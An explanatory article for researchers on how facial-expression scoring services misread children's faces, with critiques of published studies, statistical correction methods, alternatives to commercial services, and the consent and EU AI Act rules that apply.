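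Few researchers account for classifier errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used machine learning to classify text, and 85% reported measures such as sensitivity. Only 19% stated that the classifier's mistakes might introduce measurement error, and one study corrected for them. Even a highly accurate classifier can bias results if its mistakes correlate with other variables in the analysis.

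### Could known errors explain the fearful faces?

The open-mouth error probably doesn't explain Xue and colleagues' result on fear. The error raises the surprise score, but they name fear, not surprise, among the features of videos meant for children. If the seven scores have a fixed total, a falsely high surprise score would lower the fear score. Face++ may still exaggerate fear in children's faces for some other reason, but that needs a separate test, for example on photographs of children and adults with neutral expressions, taken with the same camera.

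Most of the "fear" labels that Face++ gave to Küntzler and colleagues' film stills of adults were wrong, which is some reason to suspect its fear scores for videos too. If it made this mistake more often with children than with adults, videos with more children would get higher fear scores.

Even a small bias could produce a statistically significant result. At least one rater considered 719 of the videos child-directed. If every video had a usable score, a difference of about 0.7 points out of 100 between those videos and the other 3,591 would be significant in a simple comparison. Nobody could see an error of that size by looking at individual frames. The three regressions also produce dozens of slopes, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in twenty would be significant by chance if there were no real relationships.

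Children's videos may really contain more fearful-looking faces, since presenters often overact and pretending to be scared is a common game. That explanation fits the scores as well as software bias does, and if it is right, the scores are weak evidence that anyone in the videos was frightened.

The results for distressing videos add to the doubt about whether the fear score measures fear. Xue and colleagues classified the captions and found that 54% of these videos had fear-inducing content, such as frightening animals and unsettling film clips. Yet the fear score stood out in videos made for children, and the paper doesn't name fear among the features of distressing or problematic videos. This doesn't prove that the score fails, because some frightening videos, such as one of a hatching python, may show no faces at all.

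The result for happiness is better supported, because happiness is the expression that face-analysis services label best. But darkness could explain part of it. Face++ lost most of its accuracy when Yang and colleagues heavily darkened their photographs, and unsafe videos were darker, so the service may have missed more smiles in them. Xue and colleagues' regressions include brightness, which removes some of this effect. However, they assume brightness has a linear effect on the ratings, whereas the accuracy of face analysis probably stays high until a picture is quite dark and then drops quickly. Few of the videos are likely to have been as dark as Yang and colleagues' test pictures, so I would not expect darkness to explain the whole result.

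Xue and colleagues also trained a more flexible model, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the ratings from the same features. They concluded that the features "can effectively predict unsafe content". The reported errors are too small to be believable as predictions for new videos, because brightness, loudness and facial expressions can't predict people's opinions that precisely. For problematic content, the model's typical error was 0.006 on the scale from 0 to 1, and it accounted for 99.95% of the variation in the ratings. Even if all 32 people had rated every video, one person changing one answer would move that video's average by 0.031, about five times the typical error.

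The model probably memorised the videos it learned from. The paper describes a search for the best settings but no test on videos the model hadn't seen. This matters because Xue and colleagues suggest that platforms use such features to help flag harmful videos, though not as the only criterion. If the software tends to misread some groups' smiles, a filter that treated unhappy faces as a warning sign would also repeat those errors.

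### Smiles in a preschool class

*A holographic mobile-based application for practicing pronunciation of basic English vocabulary* (Cerezo, Calderón and Romero, 2024) used expression scores as an outcome in a comparison of three ways of teaching English words to 70 Spanish children aged 4 and 5. One class used pictures in books and on the board, another used a phone app with a cartoon robot teacher, and the third used the same app with the robot projected as a hologram. In the fourth week, an observer photographed each child halfway through a five-minute turn and again at the end. Microsoft's service scored the 140 photographs.

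| Average score (0 to 1) | Books and board | Phone app | Phone app with hologram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.312 | 0.480 | 0.619 |
| Neutral | 0.667 | 0.490 | 0.321 |
| Surprise | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| Sadness | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

Cerezo and colleagues concluded that children with the hologram showed more happiness and surprise and less sadness than the others. These differences were all statistically significant, at least between the hologram class and the class with books. But the eight scores in Microsoft's output add up to 1, so the results are not independent evidence. Happiness was 0.31 higher and neutral 0.35 lower in the hologram class than in the class with books, and these two differences mostly reflect the same change.

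The result for sadness is probably an artefact of the scores having a fixed total. The average sadness score is about 1.1% of the neutral score in the class with books and 1.2% in the hologram class. If the service used softmax, the formula described earlier, this ratio would stay roughly the same if the children only smiled more and the evidence for sadness in their faces did not change. Even taken at face value, the difference in sadness scores is three thousandths of the scale, and the software did not rate any of these children as sad.

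The happiness result is also less certain than it looks. The analysis treated the 140 photographs as independent, although each child appears in at least two. Each teaching method had only one class, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from the mood of the class that day. The robot also sang and danced at the end of each activity, and the second photograph came at the end of the child's turn, so some of the smiles may be a response to the dancing robot rather than to learning with holograms.

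The viewing arrangements could also matter. Children with the phone app looked at a small screen, while those with the hologram looked at a stage in a black box. If one arrangement tilted their heads or darkened their faces more, the service's errors would differ between the classes. Cerezo and colleagues chose Microsoft's service because it can handle several faces at once and because other education researchers had used it. They do not report comparing its scores with people's labels of the same photographs.

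The main conclusion is probably still right. Microsoft's service rarely missed a happy face in the tests on photographs of children, and a difference of 0.31 is too large for most of the errors discussed here to explain. The teacher also said that the children using the app laughed and smiled a lot, the hologram group most of all, and the children's answers to a short survey were consistent with this. The expression scores support the claim that the hologram class smiled more, but they add little to the claim that the children preferred the hologram, which the survey addressed directly.

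### Guessing who comments on YouTube

Researchers have also used estimated ages to check whether children use a website. Araújo, Magno and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing videos, audience and advertising in Youtube channels for kids*, collected over 14 million comments on 41 children's channels and ran the commenters' profile pictures through Face++. Face++ estimated that 54.9% of the faces on Brazilian channels and 46.8% of those on American and British channels were 12 or younger. Most countries required YouTube users to be at least 13.

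Araújo and colleagues argue that their figures are lower bounds because they collected evidence conservatively. This would be true if Face++ missed some children but never mistook anyone else for a child. But if its errors are normally distributed with a mean absolute error of 2 years, a teenager who has just turned 14 has a 34% chance of an estimate below 13. To support the software's quality, they cite a published accuracy of over 90% for detecting faces, which is a different task from estimating age. They leave its accuracy on profile pictures to future work.

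The profile pictures are a bigger problem. A mother may use a photograph of her baby, and a child may comment from a parent's account, so even perfect age estimates would sometimes describe the wrong person. Face++ found a face in the pictures of only 4.3% of the Brazilian commenters and 0.5% of the others, and people who show a face may differ in age from those who use a cartoon or a logo.

Some of these errors raise the estimated share of children and others lower it. The errors would have to be enormous for none of the commenters to be children, so the study is good evidence that children under 13 commented on these channels. It is weak evidence that they made up half of the commenters, because crude scores are often too inaccurate to measure how common something is, even when they can show that it happens.

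### When the company changes the model

Researchers who score the same frames a year apart may get different results, because companies can replace the model behind a service without telling customers. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, tested commercial services for speech, text sentiment and facial expressions on the same material in the spring of 2020 and again a year later. In 12 of 36 combinations of service and test set, accuracy changed by more than one percentage point, sometimes for the worse. Two of the 12 involved facial expressions. Microsoft's accuracy on one collection of faces rose from 81.4% to 84.4%, and Google's on another fell from 66.3% to 65.2%.

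*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, added a third round in May 2022. Across four collections with about 340,000 photographs, Face++ gave almost every face the same label in all three years. Microsoft's service changed about 3% of its labels on one collection, but its accuracy stayed the same because it corrected some mistakes and made an equal number of new ones.

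For expressions, the average confidence moved by at most about 1.4 points, but other kinds of service changed much more. By 2022, Everypixel's software for listing the objects in a picture gave a different answer for about 70% of the pictures in one collection. The confidence scores from Microsoft's speech service rose by 31.7% on one test while its accuracy fell slightly. A rise like that would greatly affect a study that averages scores, even if every label stayed the same.

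These findings are reassuring about Face++ up to May 2022. They don't cover the version that Xue and colleagues used on videos downloaded in October 2023, or any later version. They also don't cover changes to the list of emotions. When Amazon added fear to its list in 2019, faces that had previously received another label could be labelled fearful. A study that scored each month's videos as they arrived would have started recording fear in children that summer.

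The danger is greatest in studies of change over time. If a researcher scores a school's 2025 videos in 2025 and its 2026 videos in 2026, and the company releases a new model in between, any difference between the models looks like a difference between the children. Scoring both years' videos with the same model avoids this, but another team can't repeat the study exactly once that model is no longer available, as is the case with the one Cerezo and colleagues used.

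### The case for using the scores

The strongest argument for using the scores is that they make large studies practical. At ten frames per video, Xue and colleagues' collection would yield about 43,000 frames. At ten seconds per frame, one person would need about 120 hours to rate them, and a study normally needs at least two raters so that it can measure their agreement. Chen, Jin and colleagues list the Face++ price in 2022 as $5 for 10,000 images, or about $22 for the whole collection. Without automatic scores, many studies of what children watch would realistically have to be much smaller or would not be done at all.

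The scores are also consistent. People get tired when they label faces for hours, and they often disagree with each other, as Kalantarian and colleagues' raters did. Software applies the same rule to every frame as long as the model stays the same, and other teams can apply that rule too. Human raters may also be biased, seeing more anger in some children's faces than in others. But consistency is an advantage only when the rule is reasonable, because a service that mistakes talking for surprise will do so in every video.

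Averaging over many videos removes much of the random error. If the errors in the videos' average fear scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 6 points, the error in the average of 719 videos has a standard deviation of only 0.22 points. A score that is nearly worthless for one child can therefore be informative about a large group. Averaging does not remove errors that go in the same direction in every video, but these cancel out in a comparison if they are equally large in both sets of videos.

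The most defensible studies therefore compare scores recorded under similar conditions. For example, a researcher could ask whether children in toy videos smile more after they open the box than before. Each child would be compared with herself, in the same room and in front of the same camera, so her age, her skin tone and the lighting would affect both sets of scores about equally. Talking could still bias the comparison if she talks more after opening the box. Smile scores are safer to compare here than surprise scores, because an open mouth is more likely to distort surprise scores.

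Scores can still be useful when their errors differ between groups. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found in simulations that researchers can get sound estimates even from biased classifiers of modest accuracy if they correct for the errors using a sample of human labels. Newer methods, such as the one in Chew and Williams's *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026), also allow for mistakes in the human labels. Xue and colleagues could have labelled a few hundred of their own frames in a few hours, and this could have shown whether the fear scores reflected the children's expressions or errors in the software.

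## How can a study check and correct the scores?

A few hours of labelling could have tested Xue and colleagues' fear scores and also corrected their results. The researcher compares people's labels with the service's on a validation sample, then uses the differences in a formula to adjust the estimate. This works only if the sample covers every group the study compares. The adjusted results also can't be more accurate than the people's labels, which describe how the children looked.

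### Drawing and labelling the sample

A study that compares children with adults, or girls with boys, could check its scores in five steps:

1. List every frame in the study, including those in which the service found no face, and draw frames at random within each group. People or school records should decide who belongs to which group, because the service's age estimates would bring their own errors into the check.
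2. Spread the frames over as many different children as possible.
3. Have at least two people, and preferably three, label each frame without seeing the scores or each other's answers.
4. Report how well these people agreed, and keep the frames on which they disagreed.
5. Report sensitivity and the false-positive rate for each group separately, with confidence intervals that treat children, not frames, as the independent units.

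The labellers shouldn't see the scores, because a person who reads "fear 62" next to a face will probably see some fear in it. They should keep the difficult frames, because the service scored those too. Kalantarian and colleagues' accuracy figures cover only the clearest half of their footage, while a study's averages normally include the less clear frames as well.

Raw agreement between labellers is misleadingly high when an expression is rare. Suppose two people each label 5% of frames "surprise" and agree on 96% of all frames. They would agree on 90.5% of frames by chance (0.05² + 0.95²), so Cohen's kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.58. That is below the standard in *Smiling in time*, a study of babies' smiles, whose six coders had to reach a kappa of 0.70 with a senior coder before they could work alone. The senior coder then labelled about 15% of the infant videos again, and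 the kappas were 0.83 for four-month-olds and 0.89 for eight-month-olds.

Rare expressions also make sensitivity hard to measure. If 2% of frames show fear, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of them. With a measured sensitivity of 50%, the true value could then be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Labelling extra frames that the service flagged helps, provided the researcher corrects for the oversampling when calculating sensitivity.

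Suppose a service labels 500 of 10,000 frames "fear", and people check 200 of those and 200 of the other 9,500. They see fear in 60 of the flagged frames and 2 of the others. Scaled up, that means 150 frames showing fear among the flagged frames and 95 among the rest, so sensitivity is 150 ÷ 245, or 61%. A researcher who forgot to scale up would calculate 60 ÷ 62 and report 97%. The 61% is uncertain, because seeing fear in two more of the 200 unflagged frames would cut it to 44%, so it would be wise to label more of them.

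### Counting children

Errors in frames of the same child are correlated, which limits the value of extra labels just as it limits the value of extra footage. If that correlation is r and each child contributes m labelled frames, n frames are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r at 0.5, 20 frames from each of 30 children are worth about 57 independent frames. Two frames from each of 300 children are worth 400, for the same amount of labelling.

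Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the effect of treating frames from the same video as independent, using 67,062 frames from 2,266 Japanese news broadcasts. People and a face-recognition program had each marked the frames in which the prime minister appeared. The program's errors in frames of the same broadcast had a correlation of 0.50. Broska and Howes repeatedly hid some of the human labels and estimated the prime minister's screen time from the remaining labels and the program's output. When they treated frames as independent, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of trials. When they treated broadcasts as the independent units, the intervals contained it in 93% to 95% of trials in every setting but one.

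When people labelled every frame of about 113 broadcasts and none of the others, even the improved intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. Spreading the same number of labels over all the broadcasts nearly halved the typical error. Many studies of children have fewer than 113 children, so their intervals are probably too narrow as well.

The cluster bootstrap is a simple way to calculate such intervals. For a sample of 30 children, a program draws 30 children at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the labelled frames of each child drawn, and recalculates the error rates. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

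### Correcting a share

With s again the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the earlier formula for a reported share was p × s + (1 − p) × f. Solving it for the true share, p, gives

true share = (reported share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

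In the invented example from the discussion of group errors, false alarms made children appear surprised more than twice as often as adults. The correction gives:

- Children: (17.25% − 15%) ÷ (60% − 15%) = 5%
- Adults: (7.75% − 5%) ÷ (60% − 5%) = 5%

The false difference disappears only because the correction uses each group's own error rates. Pooling the two groups would have given both a false-positive rate of about 10%. The corrected shares would then be 14.5% for children and an impossible −4.5% for adults, and the gap would grow from 9.5 points to 19. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two language models. When both models shared the same error rates, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence, and in some simulations it was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

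The correction also becomes unstable when s − f is small, because it divides by that difference. Microsoft's 2018 service detected 16.5% of fearful faces and labelled no other faces as fearful, so s − f was 0.165 and the correction would multiply any error in the reported share by about six.

A small validation sample makes the result very uncertain. Lee and colleagues give the standard error, which for a share is approximately

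√(R(1 − R) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + p² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁) ÷ (s − f)

where R is the reported share, n is the number of frames the service scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled frames without and with the expression. Suppose the service scored 10,000 independent children's faces and people labelled 200 others, of which 10 showed surprise. The standard error is then 5.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval around the corrected 5% runs from below zero to about 16%.

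The researcher could instead ignore the service's scores and count the labels. Ten surprised faces in 200 is also 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 8%. The correction is less precise than counting here because it estimates the false-positive rate from 190 frames, which is accurate only to within about 5 percentage points, and then divides by 0.45, which more than doubles that error.

The formula is more useful when the service is accurate or when the labelled frames have a different mix of expressions from the study's. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if surprise is more common in the labelled sample than in the study, as long as the error rates are the same in both. A researcher could therefore label a collection with many surprised faces, but posed photographs would not work because the services make different errors on video.

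A medical survey shows how much a small validation sample matters. In the survey, discussed in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020), 1.5% of people tested positive, with an interval of 1.11% to 1.97%. Only 371 samples were available to measure the test's false positives, and allowing for uncertainty about the test's errors widened one version of the interval to 0.20%–3.50%. Other methods gave intervals that included zero.

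### Correcting a regression

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that starts with the service's results for the whole study and adds the average difference between human labels and the service's scores in the labelled sample. A later version also gives the service's results a weight, which is estimated from the data. If the service is uninformative, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels. This avoids the problem that combining software with labels can give a worse estimate than using labels alone.

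Suppose the service calls 17.25% of the 10,000 children's faces surprised and 18% of the 200 labelled ones, where people saw 5%. The best weight in this example is about 0.15, and the estimate is

5% + 0.15 × (17.25% − 18%) = 4.9%

The interval is about 2.9 points either way, compared with 3.0 using the labels alone. In a large sample, this method does at least as well as the labels alone, but here it gains almost nothing because the service is poor at finding surprise. According to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of labels a study needs falls by roughly the share of the variation in people's labels that the software explains. That share is about 7% in this example, and it would be about half if scores and labels had a correlation of 0.7.

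The same idea works for regressions. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, describe a version called Predict-Then-Debias that can handle scores used as predictors, as in Xue and colleagues' study. Suppose a researcher has 4,310 videos and asks people to rate how fearful the faces look in 400 of them, chosen at random. The steps are:

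1. Run the regression on the other 3,910 videos with the service's fear scores. Call the slope A.
2. Run the same regression on the 400 labelled videos with the people's ratings. Call the slope B.
3. Run it on those 400 videos again with the service's scores. Call the slope C.
4. Calculate the corrected slope, A + (B − C).

If A is 0.040, B is 0.015 and C is 0.050, the corrected slope is 0.005, so nearly all of the apparent link between fear and the outcome would come from the software's errors. B − C measures those errors on the videos that have both kinds of rating, and A adds the precision of the large sample.

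To get a confidence interval, a program resamples the videos (or the children, if several videos show the same child) and repeats all four steps each time. The method can replace several predictors at once, so it could also correct the average age, which the regression needs to separate the effect of youth from that of fear. At ten frames per video and ten seconds per frame, each rater would need about 11 hours.

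When scores are the outcome instead, as in the comparison of children with and without a hologram teacher, researchers can use design-based supervised learning. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, designed it for exactly this use. In its simplest form, a frame that nobody labelled keeps its score, and a labelled frame receives

score + (human label − score) ÷ chance of being labelled

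Suppose a frame has a surprise score of 0.80 and had a 1-in-20 chance of being labelled by people, who saw no surprise in it. The error of 0.80 is multiplied by 20 and subtracted from the score, which gives a corrected value of 0.80 − 16, or −15.2. This value makes no sense for a single frame, but on average it cancels the errors in 19 similar unlabelled frames that kept their false score of 0.80. The researcher then runs an ordinary regression on the corrected values.

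In *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues applied this approach to images and found that even the small errors of highly accurate systems can cause substantial bias if ignored. Researchers should also store all the scores, not only the top-scoring word. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that corrections based on a language model's full set of probabilities were more efficient than those based on its single best answer.

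### What the corrections assume

These methods don't require the service to be accurate, but they do require the labelled frames to be a random sample, drawn with probabilities the researcher knows. If the labellers skipped dark or blurred frames, the correction would apply only to the clear ones. Some versions weight each frame so that the researcher can deliberately oversample flagged frames, but Broska and Howes's formula requires that a frame's chance of being labelled not depend on the scores.

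*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the service must also have produced its scores without using the labels. A researcher who adjusts the software until it matches 400 labelled videos can't use those videos to measure its errors. The same version of the model must also have scored every video in the study, because a correction measured on one version of Face++ is of little use for the next.

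Wrong human labels are a harder problem. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate labels. If labellers see anger in Black children's neutral faces more often than in White children's, the corrected result will include that prejudice, and its confidence interval will not reveal it. Chew and Williams allow for careless or inconsistent labellers by having adjudicators review some of the frames. Their corrected estimate then describes what the adjudicators would have decided, so it still includes any prejudice the adjudicators share.

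Viewers' labels cannot show what children felt, however many are collected. A researcher interested in feelings would need another source for the labelled sample, such as interviews in which children say how they felt, though children's reports also contain errors. The software would also help much less. At the correlation of 0.30 that Durán and Fernández-Dols found between facial expressions and reported feelings, even scores that measured the faces perfectly would cut the number of interviews needed by only about 9%.

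### Retraining the last layer

Researchers who use an open model can reduce its errors before correcting for those that remain. In their audit of five open models, Hallmen and colleagues retrained only the classifier head, because the frozen-features test had suggested that the errors arose there. They used a mixture of AffectNet pictures and photographs of children, and gave each photograph of a child ten times the weight of an AffectNet picture.

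For children not included in the training, accuracy rose by 21 to 27 percentage points on CAFE and by 13 to 28 points on the NIMH photographs, the two largest sets. Accuracy on AffectNet's mostly adult faces fell by at most 1.5 points. The training also reduced the error that matters most for children, which is labelling open-mouth faces as "surprise". On CAFE, the EmotiEffLib model's accuracy on these faces rose from 49% to 85%, and the share it wrongly labelled "surprise" fell from 38% to 7%.

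Most of the improvement came from the first 10 to 25 children, at about eight photographs each. Labelling the roughly 190 photographs of 25 children takes one person about half an hour. A study that can photograph its own participants showing known expressions could easily do this.

The improvement did not carry over to other collections, however. When Hallmen and colleagues trained heads on three of the children's sets and tested them on the fourth, LibreFace even lost 18 points on the NIMH photographs. They found that each set shifts the model's internal descriptions of the same expression in a different direction, so a boundary that suits one set is misplaced in another. A school in Leeds therefore can't rely on a head trained on studio photographs of American children.

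These gains also come from photographs. For spontaneous video, Hallmen and colleagues expect researchers to need models that follow a face over time. A team retraining a model on its own video frames would need to validate it on different children, since a model usually does better on children it was trained on.

Customers of Face++ or Amazon Rekognition can't retrain the head, because they receive only the service's output. The closest substitute is a small program that predicts the human label from the returned scores and face measurements, like the one Howard and colleagues built to separate fear from surprise. But when a service returns 99.9 for happiness and almost zero for everything else, such a program has little information to use.

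### Alternatives to a commercial service

Open models are the most direct replacement. They run on the researcher's own computer, so no company receives the children's faces, and the researcher can keep the exact version for anyone who wants to repeat the study. But the five that Hallmen and colleagues tested were little better than guessing on children's spontaneous video.

Programs that measure action units, such as the one for babies in *Infant AFAR*, record facial movements without labelling them as emotions. A study can then report that children raised their lip corners more often in one condition and leave the reader to judge whether they were happy. The program would record a dropped jaw as a movement, without mislabelling it as surprise.

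The measurements vary in accuracy. *More than just smiling* compared FaceReader, a commercial program, with trained coders and kept only the 10 of 25 movements with an F1 score of at least 0.65. *Evaluating Open-Source Solutions for Computerized Inference of Infant Facial Affect* (Trinhammer, Egmose and colleagues, 2026) tested a free program, PyAFAR, on video of 71 four-month-olds whose expressions people had coded frame by frame. A classifier based on PyAFAR's output distinguished positive from neutral expressions with an AUC of 0.78 and positive from negative ones with an AUC of 0.76, about as well as the commercial program for babies. That is accurate enough to be useful for comparing groups but not for judging one baby, and results from four-month-olds are a poor guide to accuracy on seven-year-olds who are talking.

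General vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are the newest option. They can process a whole frame instead of a cropped face, so they could take account of context such as a dog running at the child. eMHIC's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* reports that on NimStim, a set of posed adult faces, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. But the models made the common error of mistaking fear for surprise in 36% to 52% of cases.

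Newer models have not clearly improved on this. In a 2026 test by the industry analyst AIMultiple, they scored between 51% and 67% on 70 images. Gemini 3.7 Flash recognised every happy face but only 18% of the angry ones. Seventy images are too few to rank the models or rule out progress, and scores on NimStim probably differ because its pictures are easier.

The method used to extract a vision-language model's answer also affects how accurate the model appears. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, 2026) tested these models on 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had each rated for 40 emotions. Depending on the extraction method, a model agreed with the experts less or more than the experts agreed with one another. A researcher would therefore have to validate the prompt and the extraction method along with the model.

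Researchers already use these models on videos of children. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* applies them to home videos. Wei, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*, used GPT-4.1-mini and keyword rules to look for signs of exploitation in YouTube videos by child influencers. The model processed titles, descriptions and thumbnails. Unlike many studies, this one compared its labels with human labels for 107 videos.

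Compared with people's labels for 107 videos, the software had a sensitivity of 96%, a positive predictive value of 68% and an overall accuracy of 77%. These figures imply that it flagged 48 of the 50 videos that people considered exploitative and 23 of the other 57, a false-positive rate of about 40%. It would therefore report 66% of these videos as exploitative, while people found 47%. The study's headline share of 26.5% uses a stricter cut-off, to which these rates don't apply. Wei and colleagues then used the scores to predict view counts. If clickbait titles both raise the score and attract viewers, part of the link they found could come from the software's errors. The labelled videos could be used for a correction of the kind Kluger and colleagues describe, though the intervals would be wide.

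Human coders remain the best choice for small studies. They can watch the clip with sound and follow a child who turns her head, and the footage doesn't have to leave the university. They are expensive, though, and prediction-powered inference reduces the cost only as far as the software is accurate. For a few hundred frames, a researcher should probably skip the software. For tens of thousands, the realistic option is to combine a labelled sample with an open model or a commercial service, chosen by comparing their errors on that sample.

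### Consent and the law

Sending a frame to a face-analysis service gives a company a picture of a child. Parents who let a school film a lesson or who post a family video on YouTube have not necessarily agreed to that. Before uploading anything, researchers should find out whether the company keeps the images, in which country, and whether it uses them to train its models. They should put the answers in the consent form and explain the study to the children in words they understand.

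Photographs from research collections also have licence conditions. Hallmen and colleagues kept the children's photographs under their original licences and never uploaded them, which was possible because all five models ran on their own machines. Anyone repeating the 2018 test of commercial services would first have to check that the licences allow uploading. Hallmen and colleagues also say that emotion predictions should not drive diagnostic, disciplinary or access decisions, and that any use requires consent, human oversight and validation on the population concerned.

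Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover all emotion recognition. Scoring faces in family videos from YouTube falls outside it, though other parts of the Act and data-protection law may apply.

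The ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices. In its summary of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the law firm CMS lists happiness, sadness, anger and surprise among the emotions covered, which include the usual labels of a face-analysis service. According to EPALE, an EU website for adult educators, the Commission's reasons are that the technology can be intrusive and discriminatory and can affect the privacy, dignity and freedom of thought of students and teachers. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

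Article 2(6) of the Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but eucrim reports that the Commission wants the Act's exclusions read narrowly. A model that a university builds for one study fits the exemption. Amazon Rekognition, which Amazon built to sell, may not, even when a researcher uses it. Researchers who wanted to run a commercial service on pupils' faces today, as Cerezo and colleagues did in Spain before the ban, would need legal advice.

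What the school does with the results also matters. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal commentary, argues that "use" depends on how people rely on a system once it is part of an institution's routines, and includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a research project gave teachers a weekly chart of each pupil's happiness, it would start to look like the practice the ban is meant to stop.

Under Recital 18 of the Act, detecting an obvious expression such as a smile or a frown is not emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. Amazon's software returns smiles separately from its emotion labels, so a classroom study could count smiles with the emotion scores switched off.
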